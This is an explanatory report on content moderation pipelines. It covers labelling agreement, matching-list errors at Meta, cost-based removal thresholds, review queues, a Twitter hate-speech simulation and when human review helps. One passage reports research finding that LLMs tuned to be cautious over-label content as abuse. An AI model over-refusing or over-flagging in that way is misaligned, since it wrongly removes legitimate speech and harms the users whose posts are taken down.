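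*A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (2022), by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues at Google, describes a pool of 400 generalist and 150 expert raters. A rater marks the stretch of video that breaks a rule and says which of several hundred detailed policies it breaks. The marks train a model that suggests suspicious stretches to later raters, whose corrections train it further. In the early version, the engineers had to infer that a stretch was harmless if the rater hadn't marked it, even though the rater might not have watched it. They later added a button for rejecting a suggestion, which gave the model examples that a person had looked at and found acceptable. To measure quality, the team had one expert and two generalists review each video and treated the expert's answer as correct.

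Labellers disagree most about abuse that avoids abusive words. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people judging implicitly toxic statements agreed only moderately, and another in which self-deprecating people marked more messages as harmful. In a third, the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" seemed neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone, which a written transcript omits.

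A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's discount for chance agreement matters because violations are rare. Two people who each picked 2.7% of posts at random and called them unsafe would still agree on about 95% of posts, but their kappa would be around zero. Majumdar and colleagues had two people judge each of 4,000 Bluesky posts and a third settle the differences. They report a kappa of 0.81, which is high. But all three people were co-authors, and several hundred contractors in different countries would probably agree less.

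When labellers disagree, a third opinion or a majority vote gives the classifier a single label but discards how close the call was. Suppose five people label two posts. All five call a slur aimed at another user hate speech, and three say the same of a bitter joke about a politician's accent. After a majority vote, both posts carry the same label. A service could instead keep the split and train the classifier to predict it, so that the joke scores about 0.6. That score would mean that 60% of labellers consider the joke hate speech, which is different from a 60% chance that it breaks the rule. Someone would still have to decide what share of labellers is enough to act on.

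Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 received psychological traits of particular users and predicted what each of them would find harmful. The model's score improved by 1.5–4.4%. But when the traits and the message pointed to opposite verdicts, as with a profane message to someone who isn't usually bothered by profanity, the model's verdict flipped in up to 9% of cases.

LLMs now do some of the labelling, and their errors follow predictable patterns. According to research that Kath and colleagues discuss, models tuned mainly to follow instructions tended to miss abuse, while those tuned on human feedback to be cautious tended to label too much content as abuse. A majority vote among several LLMs cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not a bias they all share.

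A single careless label has little effect on a classifier because thousands of others outweigh it, but a mistake that many reviewers share does much more harm. If most reviewers take a dialect for aggression, the classifier will learn to do the same and will apply the error to every post it scores. It may also send reviewers more posts in that dialect, which produces more of the same wrong labels. Labels can also leave out the reason for a decision. If a label records that a post broke the rule on threats but not that the threat was in the caption, the classifier may learn to treat the photograph as a sign of a threat. Palla and colleagues note that services often find it impractical to relabel their data after a policy changes, so a retrained classifier can go on learning from decisions that would be wrong under the new policy.

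Despite these costs, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the written policy, as OpenAI concedes.

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, has tried to moderate posts using labelled examples without retraining a model. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model reduces each post to a short summary and a few verbatim quotations. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases and the system uses the new labels.

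The company tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and reports precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1%, depending on the category. A policy change altered the right answer for 10,000 of the posts, so a classifier trained on the old labels would have learned the wrong answer for one in five. That share may be unusually high, because researchers who want to test adaptation may well choose posts on which the two policies differ. One mislabelled case does limited damage in this design because similar cases can outvote it, unless it is the only case close enough to vote.

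### Matching lists

A single entry on a matching list is always enough to determine what happens to a post that matches it. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia that followed a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers beating someone on the ground with batons. Meta removed it sixteen months later, in January 2022, when it had three views and no user had reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a list of material connected with criminal organisations, and Meta can check old posts as well as new uploads against its lists.

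The user appealed and lost, and Meta now said the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence. But Meta told the Board that 210 of the 215 users who appealed removals of the same image (98%) had won. Each successful appeal reversed one removal but left the cartoon on the list. Meta took it off the list and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board selected the case.

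The total number of copies the software removed is not public. Meta verified the number for the Board but did not let the Board publish it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems. Without the number, outsiders cannot tell what share of the affected users appealed. If most did not, the 210 successful appeals represent a small part of the damage.

Two safeguards failed. For lists of this type, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before it adds an image. If each reviewer wrongly lists 2% of harmless images, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly list only 0.04%. But reviewers with the same training, looking at the same police crest and the same batons, are likely to make the same mistake, so the second review prevents far fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Meta also had software that detected unusual numbers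 of successful appeals. It alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had re-examined the cartoon. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone who was able to judge it.

The Board asked Meta to re-examine listed images that attract many successful appeals, to set time limits for doing so, and to publish error rates for its lists under each policy. *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, gives Meta's reply. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a listed image for re-examination after a few successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. For some established lists, teams already removed images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Reviewers can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" list, which protects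 later copies from removal, so one decision can also settle thousands of cases in users' favour.

Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that matching is one part of a larger system and that later steps may correct earlier errors. In the Colombian case, appeals corrected the error for the 210 people who won them, but everyone else had to wait for the Board.

### Thresholds

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, W the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when

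(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful removal does 4 units of harm and a missed violation does 1, the threshold for removal is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A post with a 90% chance of breaking the rule comes down, because removing it does 0.4 units of harm on average and leaving it up does 0.9. A post with a 70% chance stays up, because removing it would do 1.2 units of harm on average and leaving it up would do 0.7.

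The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a missed violation, so anyone who knows a threshold can work out the ratio it implies. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes ShieldGemma, a safety model that gives the probability that a post breaks a written policy and uses a threshold of 0.5. A forum that keeps this setting is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it.

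A low threshold is justified when mistakes do little harm. For the video suggestions at Google, Deodhar and colleagues chose the threshold that found the most violations while keeping precision at 40% or more. This allows up to three in five suggestions to be wrong, which would be intolerable if the software removed videos by itself, but here a wrong suggestion only takes up some of a rater's time. Raters accepted 35% of the suggestions, slightly below the target. Thresholds can also vary within a system. Each past case in Xiaohongshu's library has its own, and Lu and colleagues require a closer match when the original violation was only implied, because harmless posts can easily resemble it.

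The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the posts that score 0.8 break the rule. Scores between 0 and 1 need not be calibrated. If only 60% of the posts that score 0.8 are violations, a system with its threshold at 0.8 removes posts that should stay up under the 4-to-1 weighting of errors. A new exception in the rules can immediately make the scores less calibrated, because the same posts still get the same scores but fewer of them are violations. Teams check calibration against human labels, so any labelling errors carry over into the calibration.

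A single quality score can hide how a moderation system trades wrongful removals against missed violations. Majumdar and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.5 achieved an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, nearly three times the 0.22 of Bluesky's own moderation system. The table converts both systems' precision and recall into approximate counts for 1,000 posts, 27 of them violations, and treats every flag as a removal.

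| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Total cost if a wrongful removal costs 4 and a miss 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 4 and a wrongful removal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 9 | 15 | 69 | 51 |

Each system makes about 24 mistakes, but Gemini is better for a service that mainly wants to avoid missed violations and much worse for one that mainly wants to avoid wrongful removals. A service therefore can't use the study's headline figure to choose between them. The counts are rough because the sample contains only 27 violations, and a different threshold or a stricter prompt might reduce Gemini's mistakes on harmless posts.

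Statistics do not determine the costs, so somebody has to decide how much wrongly removing a joke matters compared with leaving up an insult. For a company-wide change, that person can be the chief executive. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali). In the formula's terms, he raised W relative to M. He gave no figures, but raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, for example, would raise the implied cost of a wrongful removal from 4 missed violations to 19.

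Zuckerberg also said that the filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser ones. The software does not act on these lesser violations by itself, however high the score, so users have to find them, and those users may be the people under attack. At the same time, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech and misinformation. A later fall in removals would be hard to attribute to the thresholds, because some posts that used to break the rules no longer did. The users harmed by wrongful removals are often not the same people as those harmed by missed violations, and neither group sets the ratio between the two kinds of error.

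### Risk review before launch

Product designers also affect moderation, because a new way of sharing posts can spread abuse faster than any reviewer can read it. For years, Meta had staff who checked before launch whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or help toxic content spread. No update could reach users without their approval.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, a 2025 report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides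 whether to ask for it. Meta was rolling out the plan in April and May 2025.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for novel and complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including risks to young people, AI safety, and the category that covers violent content and falsehoods. Whether a decision in these areas is low-risk depends on the project. A new button colour in teenagers' accounts would formally fall under youth risk but pose little risk, while a feature that lets strangers message teenagers plainly needs a person's attention.

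The argument for the plan is that human reviewers spent time on many changes that could hurt nobody. Katie Harbath, a former public policy official at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort, provided that people checked it. The objection is that product teams now decide whether a project needs a closer look. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them on other things, including how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. If a team leaves a danger out of its questionnaire, the software may not detect it.

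Meta said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Users in the European Union may notice less of the change because, according to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland will still make decisions about products and data for the EU.

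## Reviewing flagged items

Reviewers receive posts that score too high to ignore but too low for the software to remove. They also receive posts that users and outside organisations have reported, whatever their scores. There are often more of these posts than reviewers can read, so the service has to choose which ones they see and in what order.

### How an item reaches a reviewer

Software usually passes a post to a person because the post's score is uncertain, but a service can also divide the work by type of content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) infers from the delay between posts and their labels that Bluesky runs two pipelines, an automated one for visual content and another in which people oversee particular labels.

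User reports bring in posts that the software missed or scored too low. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let people report illegal content. A full report explains why the content is illegal and includes its web address, the sender's details and a statement of good faith. Few users know enough law to write the explanation, and a report filed under the wrong heading can go to the wrong team.

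In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could help. They gave 450 people a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. Some participants had no assistant, some had one that highlighted a single legal provision and gave a short reason, and others had one that set out arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with an assistant got deliberately wrong advice on one of the two illegal posts. On that post, people who saw the arguments picked the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but it did not improve people's written explanations and sometimes made them worse.

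Better forms would not help with posts that nobody reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation at Pinterest between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to violating content. Some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

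Under Article 22 of the DSA, a national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has expertise in illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. A child-protection hotline might qualify. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority and decide them without undue delay, but they don't have to agree with them, so someone still has to judge the post. The regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger that sends too many inaccurate or poorly supported notices.

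### The review band

A service can leave each post up, remove it or pay a person to review it. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that a classifier that does well on standard tests may still do badly when a service uses its scores to choose among these actions, because some errors do more harm than others and reviewers are scarce.

The costs from the previous section show where a person is worth paying for. Let p again be the probability that a post breaks a rule. A wrongful removal costs W = 4 and a missed violation costs M = 1. A human review costs R = 0.2, which covers the reviewer's time and the harm from the reviewer's own expected mistakes. The expected costs are then:

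- leaving the post up: pM = p
- removing it: (1 − p)W = 4(1 − p)
- sending it to a reviewer: R = 0.2

A review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.2 and 0.95. Leaving the post up is better when p is below 0.2, and removing it is better when 4(1 − p) < 0.2, or p > 0.95. For a post with p = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 for leaving it up, 1.6 for removing it and 0.2 for a review.

In general, the band runs from R/M to 1 − R/W, so it narrows as reviews become more expensive:

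| Cost of a review | Leave up below | Remove above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

As the cost of a review rises to 0.8, the review band narrows until only the single threshold is left. The lower edge moves four times as fast as the upper one, because a missed violation is weighted a quarter as heavily as a wrongful removal. A service with these weights that cuts its review budget should therefore mostly leave more doubtful posts up, and only slightly increase automatic removals.

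The calculation assumes calibrated scores, as the single-threshold rule does. It also assumes that the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes is the same at every score. For a reviewer whose time counts as a loss of 0.1 per post, and who wrongly removes 2.5% of harmless posts and misses 10% of violations, the expected loss from mistakes is always 0.1. If the same reviewer wrongly removed 10% of harmless posts, the lower edge of the band would rise from 0.2 to about 0.38, while the upper edge would hardly move. Posts that are probably harmless are therefore worth sending only to reviewers who rarely remove harmless posts.

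Another assumption is that there are enough reviewers. If the band contains 50,000 posts a day and reviewers can read only 20,000, each post they review leaves another unread, so 0.2 is too low a value for R. The service could raise R until the band holds only as many posts as reviewers can read. Otherwise the queue grows, and posts that stay visible while they wait keep getting views.

The harm from a mistake also differs from post to post. If ten times as many people will see a post, a mistake about it plausibly does ten times the harm, whether the software or the reviewer makes it. If the reviewer's time counts as 0.1 and their mistakes as 0.1 on an ordinary post, the total for the popular one is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the band widens to between 0.11 and about 0.97. For a post that hardly anyone will see, the reviewer's time can outweigh the harm from any mistake, so a review may not be worthwhile.

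### Ranking the queue

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta ranks posts within each review queue by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes. One measure, called integrity value, is (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. The constant keeps a severe post from ranking very low just because few people are likely to see it.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta and two universities, lists three ways platforms rank posts for review. The first ranks posts by how likely they are to break a rule. The second multiplies that likelihood by the post's views in the most recent period, and the third multiplies it by the views still expected. For example, if one post is 90% likely to be a violation and will get 100 more views, while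 another is 30% likely and will get 10,000, the first method puts the 90% post ahead. The third puts the 30% post ahead because it accounts for 3,000 expected views of violating content, compared with 90 for the other post.

All three rules can waste reviews on posts that were about to fade anyway. In an example from the paper, put here in hours and thousands of views, one text post and one video arrive each hour, and a reviewer can check one item an hour. The text will get 2,000 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3,000 in its first hour and then, with equal probability, either none or 6,000 an hour for four more hours. If both are equally likely to break a platform rule, the review rules based on views always choose the new video, so every text gets its full 10,000 views without review. A patient reviewer would let each video run for an hour, review it only if it took off, and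 otherwise read the newest text. The views without review would then be 3,000 from the video's first hour plus, half the time, 10,000 from an unread text, for an average of 8,000.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a ranking formula that caps each post's predicted future views at a set level, so that posts with a small chance of going viral do not dominate the queue. In simulations, the formula cut views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, or matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The view counts came from real YouTube videos, but the researchers made up the probabilities of violation, so the gains on a real platform might be larger or smaller. *QUEST* (2021) presents a simulator that platforms can use to test such changes before adopting them. It can estimate, for instance, how much bad content extra reviewers in one market would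 remove.

Reddit's volunteer moderators prioritize flagged items in different ways. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some describe working from the oldest report to the newest unless something severe comes up, while others just want to empty the queue. One moderator puts human reports first because "humans are always a priority over machines". Several start with posts that the filter removed, so that they can quickly restore the harmless ones. The formulas of Gocmen and colleagues count only views of violating posts, so they would put a harmless post hidden by a filter at the bottom of the queue.

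Some user reports may never reach a person. When Facebook ran short of reviewers in March 2020, it began telling some users that, because of the volume of reports, "we weren't able to review your report this time". According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*, it was still sending this message in 2023 for reports its software judged to be lower risk. Meta said the criteria included how serious a threat the post might be and how many people were likely to see it, but declined to say how many reports were never read by a person.

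An Axios reporter flagged several anti-transgender comments on their own post. Facebook removed none of them and said it had not reviewed the reports on some. After the reporter contacted the company's press office, it removed all but three. The removed comments included at least one whose report had not been reviewed and others that Facebook had previously judged acceptable. One journalist's experience can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a low-ranked report can be correct.

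It is unclear whether Facebook still closes reports this way. If it does, a post reported for a lesser violation probably stays up when nobody reads the report, because Meta now waits for reports before acting on lesser violations. But LLMs now do much of the reviewing, so a report that no person reads may still get a decision.

### A simulated queue for a day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested how well a review queue might work across a whole platform. They sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, the month before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). The sample covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's rule on hateful conduct. The share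 of tweets that were hateful, averaged across the eight languages, was 0.29%, and users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in those languages that day.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had deleted some of the missing 20% themselves, and account suspensions explain fewer than half of the missing tweets. After controlling for other features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were not clearly more or less likely to disappear than neutral ones. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the sample contained few violent tweets.

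Software alone would not have solved the problem, because no classifier combined high precision with high recall in any of the languages. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision over all thresholds and equals 1 when every hateful tweet ranks above every other tweet. The best conventional classifier scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, reached high recall only with very low precision. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were offensive but did not attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

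The conventional classifiers were much more useful for ranking. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Someone who read only those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a pipeline in which software ranks the tweets and people read from the top. The number of tweets they can read in a day is

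n × r × h / k,

where n is the number of moderators, r the tweets each reads per hour, h the hours worked and k the number of people who read each tweet. The main version uses 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three readers. With 300 moderators this gives 300 × 100 × 8 / 3 = 80,000 tweets, so in a language with 10 million tweets a day they would read the top 0.8%. The simulation ranks each tweet by its hatefulness score times log(1 + engagement), where engagement means the likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else.

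For staffing, the study used the numbers that X reported in October 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. These moderators would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. They made a real difference in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The study also priced more ambitious goals, at 100 tweets an hour:

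| Goal, across all eight languages | Readers per tweet | Moderator positions | Annual cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets costs less than reviewing most of them because two-thirds had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while 11% attracted 80% of the total. Reviewing most hateful tweets takes only slightly more people, but many more of them have to read English, and English review costs $20 an hour in the study, compared with $4.53 for Arabic.

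With three readers, preventing 80% of the engagement in English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. In German it would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law of the time. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this well for English and German, but less well for Arabic and Turkish, where poor detection accounts for much of the high cost of review. The comparison with fines is also better evidence of what a company could afford than of what it would choose, since it would pay reviewers every year and might never receive the maximum fine.

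The results are uncertain for several reasons. The simulation assumes that every hateful tweet reviewers read is removed in time. This requires reviewers to be fast and accurate, but the study's own annotators agreed only moderately. The simulation also ranks tweets by their early engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented, whereas a real queue would have to rely on predicted views. Tonneau and colleagues call their cost estimate an upper bound because three people read every tweet, at a pace the researchers consider slow. But the estimate covers only reviewers' wages, not managers, training or equipment, so the true cost could be higher. The data are text from a single day, and the platform has since changed its owner, rules and staff.

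The test of GPT-5.1 was also fairly narrow. The model gave each tweet a yes or no rather than a score, so it could not rank them. Its instructions counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, which seems broader than the annotators' rule and may explain some of the extra flags.

### Results with later models

More recent models do very well on some tests. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared several on four English hate-speech datasets, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on test sentences constructed by researchers, but only 0.682 on real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, about the same as the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

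Even the high scores would not carry over to a live platform, where hateful texts are much rarer than in these datasets, which were between 24% and 69% hateful. If a model caught 97% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, almost 99% of its flags would be correct in a dataset that was 69% hateful. On Twitter, where 0.29% of texts are hateful, only about 9% would be.

The small test of Gemini 3.5 on random Bluesky posts came closer to real conditions, though it covered many kinds of violation. Nearly half of the model's flags were wrong, so people may still need to check what newer models flag.

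The ranking could be cheaper, however. Paschalides and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and gives each one a score, which can be used to order a queue. On the constructed sentences, Jev came within 1.6 points of the best general-purpose model on a 100-point scale and cost about 97% less.

### The reviewer's task

At Meta, a reviewer who becomes free receives the top item from a queue that matches their skills. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* says the reviewer can keep the post, remove it, transfer it to another queue or return it to the queue. The screen may also show an LLM's summary of a video transcript or a long comment thread, as Kath and colleagues note. Some reviewers see less than the case requires. For example, TSPA says outside vendors can act on a reported message but may lack the access needed to investigate the inbox of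 a possible child sex offender.

Reviewers have little time for each item. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Paul Barrett in which moderators handled 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that allows 36 to 48 seconds each. Watching the ten-minute speech in the Pakistani parliament would take as long as reviewing about fifteen posts at that rate.

A service can reduce mistakes by having more people review each post. If three reviewers each make a mistake on 10% of posts, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. The third person only needs to read the post when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time, so the same result takes an average of 2.18 readings per post instead of three. Shared training and blind spots make the real gain smaller, as the police cartoon in Colombia showed. Dobi and colleagues use a majority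 of three people as their standard for checking LLM labels at Pinterest, and found that even this majority differed measurably from a single person's review.

Adding reviewers in one language doesn't help moderate posts in another. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the engagement with hateful posts in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. A service that hires reviewers in proportion to its revenue or the political pressure in each market could easily leave a widely spoken language with almost no reviewers.

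Most reviewers at this scale work for outside vendors. According to TSPA, the vendor supervises their daily work, and the platform has no say in whom the vendor hires. Outsourcing makes it easy to add staff, but a reviewer who thinks a rule is unclear has to raise it through the vendor, so the people who wrote the rule may hear about it late or not at all. Pay varies widely by place. In 2019 Facebook set minimum wages of $18 to $22 an hour for contract moderators in the United States, depending on the city.

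The work can also damage reviewers' health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. According to medical reports filed in a Kenyan lawsuit in December 2024, more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor had been diagnosed with the disorder. These people had all gone to court, so the number can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators. Volunteer moderators see some of the same material, and TSPA notes that they often have no psychological support and may burn out.

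Automation can reduce reviewers' exposure to graphic content. Pinterest uses an LLM to label most of the content it samples to measure violations, and trained staff check only a small part of it. Reviewers may also see fewer graphic images when software takes over decisions about individual posts.

### When a model checks the reviewer

Usually the software suggests a decision and a person checks it. A service can also have the reviewer decide first. A model then judges the same post without seeing the reviewer's decision, and a second person looks at the post if the model and the reviewer disagree.

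Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers decide 1,000 posts and get 50 wrong. A model disputes 35 of those mistakes and 95 of the 950 correct decisions, so a second person has to read 130 posts. Reading all 1,000 again might catch more mistakes, but it would take almost eight times as much work. The first reviewer also forms an opinion before seeing the model's, which removes one source of automation bias. However, the second person knows there is a dispute and might side with the model too readily.

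The direct evidence for this arrangement comes from outside moderation. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined how researchers choose studies for a literature review, which, like moderation, involves applying written criteria to a long list of items. LLMs flagged some studies that people had wrongly excluded. The paper recommends using models as a second opinion, especially for novices and small teams, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much this helps.

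At Pinterest, an LLM labeled content about as accurately as human reviewers, with an F1 score within about 0.5% of theirs. Dobi and colleagues used these labels only to measure how common violations were, not to act on posts. They also found that recall differed between models by more than ten percent, so the choice of model would affect how many of the reviewers' mistakes were found. Similar accuracy doesn't ensure that a model will find those mistakes, because a model trained on the reviewers' past decisions may well agree with them when they are wrong.

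## When a human check changes the decision

More commonly, a person checks the machine's decisions, which changes results only under certain conditions. The reviewer needs enough information to judge the item, ideally including something the machine didn't have or use, and enough time to consider it. They must be able to apply the rule, which may require knowing the language and the local politics. They also need the authority to overrule the machine and enough independence from its suggestion to notice when it is wrong. When these conditions aren't met, the review is closer to confirmation, because the reviewer would approve almost anything the machine proposed.

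It is hard to tell from how often a reviewer agrees with the machine whether the reviewer is really checking its decisions. If a classifier is correct on 98 of 100 proposed removals, a flawless reviewer approves 98, only two fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A service learns more by putting known mistakes in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches, but it also has to count how many correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

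### The argument for adding a reviewer

The usual argument for a human check has three premises: machines make mistakes, people can recognise those mistakes, and people who see the machine's output will recognise them. The conclusion is that adding a reviewer reduces the number of errors.

Machines make mistakes, but whether people can recognise them depends on the item. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) concerns moderation dilemmas, and if its title holds generally, reviewers will struggle most with the posts where their help is most needed. Because of automation bias, a reviewer may also accept a mistake suggested by the machine that they could have spotted alone. Even when reviewers do correct mistakes, review may not improve decisions overall, because reviewers also overturn decisions that were right.

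Suppose a machine moderates 100 posts and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer reads all 100 and reverses five of the mistakes, but also 3% of the 90 correct decisions. Five of the machine's mistakes remain and the reviewer adds 2.7 new ones, so errors fall from 10 to 7.7. If the reviewer still reverses five of the mistakes but also 6% of the correct decisions, they add 5.4 new mistakes and errors rise to 10.4.

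In general, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s,

which is lower than e only if ce > s(1 − e). For a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors, the break-even points are:

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
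|---|---|
| 40% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who improves a poor classifier's decisions can therefore make a good classifier's decisions worse without working any differently. The table also supports sending reviewers only the kinds of posts the classifier often gets wrong, where even a fairly careless reviewer helps.

Whether a review reduces harm depends on which kinds of error it removes and adds, which a total error count doesn't show. Suppose all 100 decisions are proposed removals, and that a missed violation does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal does 4, as in the earlier examples. Before review, the 10 wrongful removals do 40 units of harm. The reviewer with the 6% rate lets 5 of them through and leaves 5.4 violations up, for 25.4 units of harm. Errors rise from 10 to 10.4, but harm falls by over a third. With the weights reversed,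 the same review would raise the harm from 10 units to 26.6.

### Experiments before LLM advice

Researchers began testing reviewers and models together on moderation tasks before LLMs were widely used to give advice. These tests provide little evidence of how accurate today's models are, but they show several distinct ways a person can contribute.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two strategies for choosing which comments a model should pass to a moderator who can read only a few. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and about a million comments from news sites. One strategy sent the moderator the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sent the comments the model was least sure about, ranked by p(1 − p), where p is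 the toxicity score. This quantity is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.09 for a score of 0.9.

Ranking comments by uncertainty worked better overall than ranking them by toxicity. The share of reviewed comments that the model had gotten wrong was more than 30 percentage points higher with uncertainty ranking, although the gap closed when the moderator could read more of the comments. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the ranking improved the combined system more than any change to the model did.

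The moderator in this study was simulated, and always right. On that assumption, the accuracy of the whole system is the model's own accuracy plus αR, where α is the share of comments reviewed and R is the share of those that the model got wrong. For a fallible reviewer, the gain becomes

α[cR − s(1 − R)].

If a reviewer reads 10% of comments and the model is wrong about 30% of those, a perfect reviewer raises overall accuracy by 3 percentage points. The reviewer from the example above, who corrects half of the errors and spoils 6% of the correct decisions, raises it by about 1.1 points. If the model is wrong about only 5% of the comments it sends for review, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Kivlichan and colleagues did not test what happens when moderators see the uncertainty scores, and they left open how best to communicate uncertainty to real moderators.

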